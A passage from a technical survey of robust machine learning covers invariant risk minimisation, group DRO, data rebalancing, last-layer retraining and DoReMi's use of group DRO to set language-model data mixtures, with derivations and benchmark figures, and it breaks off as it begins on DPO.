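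If we add the ordinary domain at $s=20$ to this pair, robust training with zero baselines gives weights of about 0.95 on $X_1$ and 0.17 on $X_2$. Its worst risk is 14.1, compared with 20 for the causal rule. Robust training keeps some weight on the spurious feature because that feature improves prediction in the noisiest domain. Some domain weights would still recover the causal rule, such as one third on the $s=20$ domain and two thirds on the reversed one. So would baselines equal to the variance of the target's own noise in each domain, but an analyst who doesn't already know the causal rule can't measure that variance directly. Worst-case training has much more evidence against the spurious feature when the training data contain counterexamples to it and someone has labelled them as a group.

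The proposition also tells us little about models that fit their training data perfectly. If the loss is zero on every example, the risk and its gradient are zero in every domain, and any weights satisfy the condition. Słowik and Bottou point out that the result then depends on which of the many perfect fits the training procedure prefers, and that this depends on regularisation, whether deliberate or built into the algorithm. They cite an unpublished finding by David Lopez-Paz that simple rebalancing of the data can help the worst group in such networks as much as regularised group DRO. In their explanation, regularisation in effect replaces each training example with a small cloud of similar ones. The model can't fit all of these perfectly, so the domains' risks differ again and the weights once more affect the solution.

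A model that fits the training data perfectly may or may not be invariant. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one speaker says that if some model makes no errors in any domain, looking for zero training error is a sensible way to find an invariant predictor, although it may take data from a great many domains. The other describes a case with more features than examples, where predicting from the cause requires weights around a million and predicting from the effect requires tiny ones. Because common training methods are biased towards small weights, they tend to produce a model that predicts from the effect.

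## 2019: invariant risk minimisation

In the example with noise levels 10 and 20, the best weight on the effect $X_2$ differs between the two domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses a constraint on the model to rule out such features.

### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues say that a representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w\circ\Phi$ across a set of domains if the same final rule $w$ is optimal in all of them. IRM looks for the most accurate such predictor on the training domains:

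$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

With squared error or cross-entropy, the constraint compares two domains only at feature values that occur in both. If the domains share no feature values, any representation satisfies the constraint.

Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that someone has already measured and named. That doesn't suit photographs, because no single pixel causes the label "cow". In IRM, $\Phi$ can be a neural network that learns features from the data, and gradient descent replaces the search through subsets of variables.

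The constraints are difficult to handle because each one contains a minimisation problem. To check a single $\Phi$ exactly, we would have to find the best final rule in every domain, and repeat this after every change to $\Phi$.

### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty $\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)$ for each domain, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in that domain and $\lambda$ is the weight on $D$. For a linear $w$ and squared error, the squared distance between $w$ and the domain's best rule is the obvious choice of $D$, but it works badly.

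To see why, take the representation $\Phi(x)=(X_1,\,cX_2)$ and the final rule $w=(1,0)$, which ignores the second feature. We want training to push $c$ to zero. For any other $c$, the best final rule at noise level $s$ is $\big(\tfrac{1}{s+1},\,\tfrac{s}{(s+1)c}\big)$, because a smaller feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The squared distance is then

$$\Big(\frac{s}{s+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

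At $s=10$ this is 1.65 for $c=1$, about 83 for $c=0.1$ and over 8,000 for $c=0.01$, and then it drops to 0 at exactly $c=0$. Gradient descent would move away from the right answer. (Arjovsky and colleagues add that the penalty approaches zero for very large $c$. With these numbers it levels off at 0.83, but the slope still points the wrong way.)

The trouble comes from dividing by $c$, which happens when we solve for the best rule. The best rule satisfies the normal equations $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, so we can instead measure by how much $w$ violates them:

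$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]\,\big\rVert^2.$$

In the example this equals $s^2c^2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $c=0$.

One loophole remains. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by it leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$, so training could shrink the penalty without making the model any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$. This costs nothing, since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling or rotation, and they show that for linear models the single number $w=1$ is enough. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and the condition for invariance is that multiplying all predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 wouldn't lower the risk in any domain. For a linear rule with coefficients $v$ and convex risks, this is

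$$v\cdot\nabla R_e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e.$$

Their Theorem 4 states that a linear rule satisfies these equations exactly when it is an invariant predictor for some linear representation.

The practical method, IRMv1, squares the same derivative and uses it as the penalty for any convex loss and any network:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

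For squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(\Phi-Y)]$. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is zero when neither raising nor lowering the confidence of all predictions together would reduce the loss. Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative overestimates its square on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply estimates from two separate batches.

This test is weaker than the original constraint because it only detects errors that a single scale factor could reduce. A network might still pass if its scores need a nonlinear correction that differs between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the average loss to rule out most such cases but left the question open. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) later constructed a predictor whose penalty is close to zero but which matches ERM on inputs far from the training data.

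### Two domains are enough in the example

The risk of the rule $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ was $R_s=s\big[(1-a_1-a_2)^2+(1-a_2)^2\big]+a_2^2$. Taking derivatives and multiplying by the coefficients gives

$$v\cdot\nabla R_s(v)=2a_2^2-2s\big[(a_1+a_2)(1-a_1-a_2)+a_2(1-a_2)\big].$$

This has to be zero at both $s=10$ and $s=20$. The bracket doesn't depend on $s$, so subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero. Then $a_2^2=0$ as well, which leaves $a_1(1-a_1)=0$. Only the rules $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ pass. The first always predicts zero. The second is the causal rule, which has half the risk in both domains, so IRM picks it.

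With only one domain, the solutions would form an ellipse in the plane of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that domain's regression lies on it. The second domain adds another ellipse, which meets the first only at these two points.

IRMv1 reaches the causal rule only in the limit of large $\lambda$. The table shows the rules that minimise its objective in this example. The last column again gives the risk at $s=10$ with the effect reversed.

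| $\lambda$ | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Risk at $s=10$ | Risk at $s=20$ | Risk with $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
| 100 | 0.74, 0.46 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.92, 0.23 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.99, 0.06 | 8.9 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Limit | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The learned rule approaches the causal rule slowly as $\lambda$ grows, because the penalty is very flat near the causal rule. If $a_1$ adjusts to compensate, a small weight $a_2$ adds only about $0.8\lambda a_2^4$ to the penalty term, while it lowers the total risk in proportion to $a_2$. The sample code in Arjovsky and colleagues' appendix, which covers the same equations with other noise levels, multiplies the prediction error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 100,000.

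### How many domains the theory requires

Theorem 9 in the IRM paper gives a more general guarantee for linear models. The target depends on hidden causes $Z_1$:

$$Y=\gamma\cdot Z_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X=S(Z_1,Z_2).$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The other variables $Z_2$ may be correlated with anything, including $\varepsilon$. We observe only $X$, a linear scrambling of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from which a linear map can recover $Z_1$. If the training domains are diverse enough, a linear representation elicits an invariant predictor across them exactly when it does so across every domain that fits this description.

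Arjovsky and colleagues call the diversity condition linear general position. With $d$ observed features and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent features), it requires more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training domains. For 100 features, this means more than 199 domains if the representation keeps one feature, but more than 52 if it keeps 50. The domains must also differ in the right way. If a rule with coefficients $v$ passes in training but isn't the causal rule $v^*$, then in each domain the vector

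$$q_e=\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top](v-v^*)-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$$

must be one that the representation maps to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can do that only within a space of dimension $d-r$. General position says that the vectors $q_e$ always span more dimensions than that, so no such rule exists.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the condition fails only for a set of covariance matrices of measure zero, so covariances drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely satisfy it. But real domains don't get their covariances that way. Often only one mechanism changes between domains, as in the river valleys that differ only in rainfall. The rule $0.5X+0.5Z$, which relies on the gauge, gives $q_e=0$ in all of them, so even a thousand such valleys would not satisfy the condition.

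In other cases the formula requires far more domains than necessary. It gives more than three for the example with two noise levels, where two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues also ran simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal features, for which the formula gives more than 12 domains. They used three, and IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, some of which had hidden confounders or scrambled features.

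The paper has no such theorem for nonlinear models, which are the main reason to want IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that each new domain also removes one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, but wrote that they could not formulate and prove a nonlinear version of general position.

### Colored MNIST

The paper's best-known experiment uses Colored MNIST, a dataset in which a spurious feature, colour, predicts the label better than the digit itself does in the training domains. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. The experimenters then flip a random 25% of the labels, so that even a perfect digit classifier is right only 75% of the time. Finally, they colour each digit red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of the pictures in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

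The label noise is essential to the design. Without it, a network that reads digits well would have no use for colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

Worst-case training would still have relied on colour. Predicting from colour alone is right for 80% of the pictures in one training domain and 90% in the other, while predicting from the digit is right for 75% in both. Colour is therefore the minimax choice, because its worst accuracy is higher. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) measured this on their own version of the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Minimising loss on the worse of the two training domains gave 84.3% accuracy in training and 15.2% at test.

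*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the example by replacing each picture with two numbers, one for the digit class and one for the colour. These and the label are coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Under squared error, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in the first domain and 0.8 times the colour in the second, so no rule based on colour alone satisfies IRM's condition. The best prediction from the digit alone is 0.5 times the digit in both domains. IRM and its version with a scalar $w$ both return this digit rule, which has a loss (half the squared error) of 0.375 in all three domains. The ERM rule has a loss of 0.985 at test, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

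IRM performs strongly on the real images, but its training and test accuracy differ by about four points, whereas a network that ignored colour would have the same accuracy in both, up to chance. Arjovsky and colleagues confirm that the network is only approximately invariant, least so for its most extreme scores, and suspect this is because too few pictures have such scores. They also note that methods that match the distribution of features within each class across domains could in principle solve this task equally well, because the mix of digits is the same in every domain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparing domains can remove a spurious feature, but weaker evidence that IRM's particular comparison is needed.

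### What the user has to supply

IRM needs domain labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that these are unavailable in many applications, which has led to methods that infer them.

The domains also have to differ in how the spurious feature relates to the target. If colour disagreed with the label for 15% of the pictures in both training domains, a rule that used colour and digit together would be invariant and more accurate than one that used the digit alone, so IRM would select it. No statistic of the training data would reveal the mistake. In Colored MNIST, the experimenters knew that colour was spurious and set the disagreement rate to 10% in one training domain and 20% in the other.

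The penalty weight $\lambda$ differs widely between experiments. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original Colored MNIST settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which produced a $\lambda$ of about 91,257, with a warm-up of 190 steps before the full penalty applied. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a variant with three training domains and a smaller network, and its search selected a $\lambda$ of 20. In the experiments of *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021), raising the weight gradually from zero was crucial for IRM to converge.

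With a range this wide, a developer has to tune $\lambda$ on some data, and the choice of data can decide the outcome. If the developer held out some pictures from the two training domains and kept the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on them, they would choose a tiny penalty or none, because ERM does far better than IRM in those domains. The network would then go back to using colour. In the table of $\lambda$ values above, too, the risk in both training domains rises with every increase in $\lambda$. Holding out one whole training domain wouldn't help either, because colour is a good guide in both domains and IRM would have only one left to learn from.

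Researchers therefore often tune on the test domain. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) searches penalty weights from 10 to 100,000 and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on validation data distributed like the test data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) follows the same practice, which it describes as standard for this dataset. It adds that the ranges of settings for all methods came from "peeking at test-domain performance", which it describes as not ideal but hard to avoid.

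How much this undermines the results is debatable. A single number can't specify which feature a network should drop, so IRM must still learn that from the difference between the training domains. But the number does determine whether the network gives up almost 17 points of training accuracy, and only someone who has seen the colours reverse has a reason to choose that. A user with labelled pictures from the test domain could also simply train on them. Scores tuned this way are best read as what IRM can achieve with help from test data, and a user without data from the new domain should expect lower scores.

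### Invariance as a game

Ahuja and colleagues dropped the penalty by treating training as a game between the domains. Each training domain has its own final classifier, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, changing each one to lower the risk on its own domain. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when changing any one classifier alone cannot lower its domain's risk.

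They prove that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. If the other domains' classifiers are held fixed, one domain's classifier can be chosen to make the average equal any permitted classifier. So if no change to that classifier would lower the domain's loss, the average must already be the best classifier for that domain, and at an equilibrium this is true for every domain. The proof covers nonlinear classifiers, which Arjovsky and colleagues had left for later. But as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, it establishes invariance only across the training domains, and in the nonlinear case it doesn't guarantee good predictions in unseen domains.

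On Colored MNIST, the better of the game's two versions reached a test accuracy of 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs. IRM reached 62.8%, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On coloured pictures of clothing instead of digits, the two versions reached 69.3% and 70.2%, while IRM reached 55.3%.

The version that does better on the digits gives the classifiers the whole image, including its colour. If the classifiers are flexible enough, the theorem implies that this game has no equilibrium, because the best prediction from digit and colour together differs between the domains. In practice, training oscillates. In the clothing experiment, accuracy on the training data swung between about 88%, when the average classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stop training during one of the low phases, once accuracy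 falls below a threshold that they set by looking at the accuracy plot. The threshold serves the same purpose as the penalty weight, and choosing it also requires knowing that the model with lower training accuracy is the one to keep.

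## 2019 to 2026: worst cases over labelled groups

To tune IRM on Colored MNIST, a developer has to suspect that colour will stop being reliable. A developer who suspects this can also act on it directly, by recording the colour of every training picture and training for the worst combination of label and colour. Sagawa and colleagues took this approach a few months after the IRM paper. They formed groups based on known spurious correlations and minimised the largest average loss in any group.

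### How group DRO finds the worst group

Computing the average loss of every group before each training step would be far too slow on a large dataset. The group DRO algorithm instead keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws a group $g$ at random, draws an example from that group, and makes two updates:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell(\theta;(x,y))},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

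Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Between the two updates, the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1. A high loss raises a group's weight, so the group's examples change the model more.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.5, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. If the losses stayed the same, ten rounds would bring the weights to 0.82 and 0.18. In practice, the first group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop moving apart once the losses are equal.

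An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their gradual version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover their experiments. With their version, a pass through the data takes about as long as in ordinary training, to within 5%.

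### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. That gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Two later papers discussed below print these counts with the two kinds of bird swapped.)

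The other two datasets contain spurious correlations that were not added on purpose. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence often go with a contradiction. The smallest of its six groups consists of the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

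The experiments started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
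| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With default settings, the networks fit nearly every training example, and ERM's worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9% on all three datasets. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. A network can fit the Waterbirds training set by using the background for most birds and memorising the 56 waterbirds on land, but this doesn't help it classify a new picture of a duck in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under these conditions. That fits the other two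 datasets but is too strong for Waterbirds, where their table shows a gain of 17 points.

A strong penalty on large weights (10,000 times the default on Waterbirds, 1,000 times on CelebA) stops the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines which examples it fits poorly. ERM fits the small groups poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set drops to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Regularisation alone therefore worsens performance on the smallest groups, and the gains come from combining it with the worst-case objective.

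Even a regularised network generalises less well in a small group. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With the best value on Waterbirds, $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

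### Regrouping Colored MNIST

As the previous section explained, worst-case training over the two training domains of Colored MNIST selects a classifier based on colour over one based on the digit. The result changes if we pool the domains and group the pictures by label and colour instead of by domain. We calculated the figures below for this report from the way the dataset was constructed.

| Rule | First domain | Second domain | Two groups with the usual colour for the label | Two groups with the unusual colour |
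|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The digit rule scores 75% in every group because the experimenters flipped labels at random and then chose each colour based only on the resulting label. The worst-case accuracy over the four groups is 0% for the colour rule and 75% for the digit rule, so minimax now selects the digit rule.

No rule that combines digit and colour can exceed 75% accuracy in its worst group. The red pictures all share a colour, so a rule can only use the digit to distinguish between them. If it predicts label 1 for a share $p$ of the high digits and a share $r$ of the low ones, its accuracy is $0.75p+0.25r$ on red pictures with label 1 and $0.25(1-p)+0.75(1-r)$ on those with label 0. These accuracies add up to $1+0.5(p-r)$, which is at most 1.5, so accuracy is 0.75 or lower in at least one of the two groups.

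The regrouping also brings the test domain into the uncertainty set, so going from training to test means interpolating between groups rather than extrapolating beyond the training domains. Colour disagrees with the label in 90% of test pictures, but in only 10% to 20% of pictures in any mixture of the two training domains. A mixture of the four groups can have any share of disagreement, including 90%, so a rule that is right at least 75% of the time in every group is also right at least 75% of the time at test.

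This answers part of the 2019 argument. Minimax training can reject a spurious feature if the data are divided so that the feature fails in one of the groups. The objective is the same in both cases, so the choice of groups explains the different result. Dividing the pictures by label and source would not have helped, because colour would still match the label for 80% or 90% of the pictures in each group.

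The other part of the argument still holds, because group DRO needs someone to identify colour as a possible problem and record it for every picture, whereas IRM needs only each picture's source. If the thickness of the pen strokes also correlated with the label in both domains, groups based on colour would give no direct protection against it. Group DRO also needs examples in every group. If colour had matched the label in every training picture, two of the four groups would be empty, and no weighting could make up for the missing examples.

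Training on worst-group loss can still help when the group labels are somewhat wrong. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

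### Is the minimax step needed?

If most of the benefit comes from having group labels, a simpler method that uses them might perform as well as group DRO. One such method trains on the average loss but samples every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO and ERM, tuning all three over the same penalties and stopping times. On Waterbirds, equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. On CelebA, the figures were 83.3%, 88.9% and 47.8%, in the same order. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

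Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded data until every group was the same size as the smallest. For Waterbirds that leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ordinary ERM network on all the data. They then replaced its last layer, which turns features into a prediction, with one fitted to a small held-out set with groups of equal size.

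Both papers add a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Reported by | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
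| Discarding data to equalise groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Retraining the last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Kirichenko and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO has the highest average over four datasets, at 80.5%, compared with 78.8% for discarding data. That lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, since discarding data averages 82.2% over the other three datasets and group DRO 81.3%. Discarding data is also much faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the reduced dataset, compared with 39 minutes per pass for group DRO.

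Discarding data also depends less on regularisation than group DRO or equal sampling does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for discarding data, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. The reason is well understood for linear classifiers. When a line can separate the classes, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to it. Changing the weights of those examples doesn't move the boundary, but removing some of them does.

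MultiNLI is different because negation words appear in only about 7% of the second sentences. A model that relied on them alone would do badly, so it has to learn other features. Equalising the groups discards more than 95% of the data to remove a mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues attribute group DRO's advantage of more than 8 points to its ability to adjust the weights according to the losses. This is the best evidence that the minimax step helps. It comes from one dataset, but Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap there.

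The table also shows how much the results depend on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% for ERM on CelebA, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 46.9%. The first group chose their settings and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, while the second gave ERM no group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, the average result fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding data. Group labels seem to matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

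### What the network has already learned

Retraining the last layer can only work if the ordinary network has learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing their Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision. On a version of coloured MNIST, retraining the last layer recovered the digit with nearly optimal accuracy from networks whose worst-group accuracy had been 0%.

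The Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but some of the other tests used networks with no earlier training. The method did less well when the spurious feature always matched the label in training and was far simpler than the real feature. In the training pictures for one such test, a handwritten 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck.

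Another result suggests that the last layer is only part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained just the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, to make the network rely more on shape. In pictures where shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81.4%.

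Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in this dataset have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the cancers do. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The latter became the group with the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by only about 13 points.

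Le and colleagues also found units in the network that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when both were present. A new last layer can give such a unit more or less weight, but can't separate the two responses. They based this finding on maps of which parts of an image activate a unit, and acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can also discard key information before its last layer. They retrained the classifier on features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

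All these methods protect against changes in the proportions of labelled groups. On three of the four benchmarks, balancing protects about as well as minimax training does.

### Groups with noisy labels

A group with noisy labels causes the same trouble for minimax training as the domain with bad cameras mentioned earlier. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, trace the problem to one term of the squared error. Let $h_0(x)$ be the true average of the target given $x$. The squared error of a model $h$ in a group $D$ splits into two parts:

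$$\mathbb{E}_D[(Y-h(X))^2]=\mathbb{E}_D[(h_0(X)-h(X))^2]+\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)].$$

The second part is noise that no model can remove. With a single distribution, it adds the same constant to every model's loss and so doesn't affect the choice of model, but when the objective is the maximum loss over groups, it can determine which group has the highest loss.

Suppose the noise is 9 in group A and 1 in group B. One model has a squared distance from $h_0$ of 0.5 in A and 4 in B, so its losses are 9.5 and 5. A second model has a squared distance of 1 in both, so its losses are 10 and 2. Minimax loss picks the first model, although its largest squared distance from $h_0$ is four times that of the second. Minimax regret leaves out the noise and picks the second.

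Computing regret takes a separate model for every group, which is expensive when there are many. Hastings and colleagues avoid this by letting an adversary choose a function $f$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[2\,(Y-h(X))\,f(X)-f(X)^2\big].$$

The noise in $Y$ averages to zero for every $x$, so we can replace $Y$ with $h_0(X)$. The best choice of $f$ is then the model's own error, $h_0-h$, and the maximum is the squared distance between $h_0$ and $h$, without the noise. If the adversary's functions are flexible enough, minimising the worst of these maximum values across the groups has the same effect as minimising regret. Hastings and colleagues report comparable performance and shorter running times on CelebA.

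### Choosing training data for language models

Group DRO also minimises regret, or something close to it, in its best-known use for language models. A language model learns from a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code, and its developers must decide how much of each to include. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) treat the sources as domains and use group DRO to choose the proportions.

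The method has three steps. First, a small reference model trains in the ordinary way on a default mixture. A second model of the same size, the proxy, then trains with group DRO on its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's. For the proxy's parameters $\theta$ and source weights $\alpha$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i(\mathrm{ref})\big),$$

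where $L_i$ is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on source $i$. Subtracting the reference loss stops text that is hard for any model from dominating the maximum. The third step discards the proxy and keeps only its weights $\alpha$, averaged over training. The full-sized model then trains in the ordinary way on data in those proportions. This makes practical use of the link between robust training and reweighting from the section on worst-case training over domains, since group DRO finds the weights and average-case training does the rest.

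Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters each to choose the mixture of training data for a model with 8 billion. The data came from The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the same size of model trained on The Pile's default mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

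The new mixture made the model better at predicting text from all 22 sources, even those whose share had shrunk. General web text grew from 11% of the data to 61%, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, so training more on the text in between can improve predictions on every source. Part of the gain probably reflects a weak baseline, since The Pile's makers had set its proportions by rules of thumb.

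On a second collection with eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did no better than equal proportions. A second round, which used the first round's weights to train the reference model, matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks. The weights aren't unique, however. When the proxy model had one billion parameters, DoReMi gave most of the weight within The Pile to a different source of web text.

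In DoReMi, the worst case is the source on which the small proxy model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. Optimising for this case guards against a mixture that neglects a learnable source. The large model is then trained to minimise an average loss, so the method doesn't guarantee its loss on any particular source. Dividing the data by source also doesn't identify which features within each source are spurious.

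### Groups of people with different preferences

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate model of the raters. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

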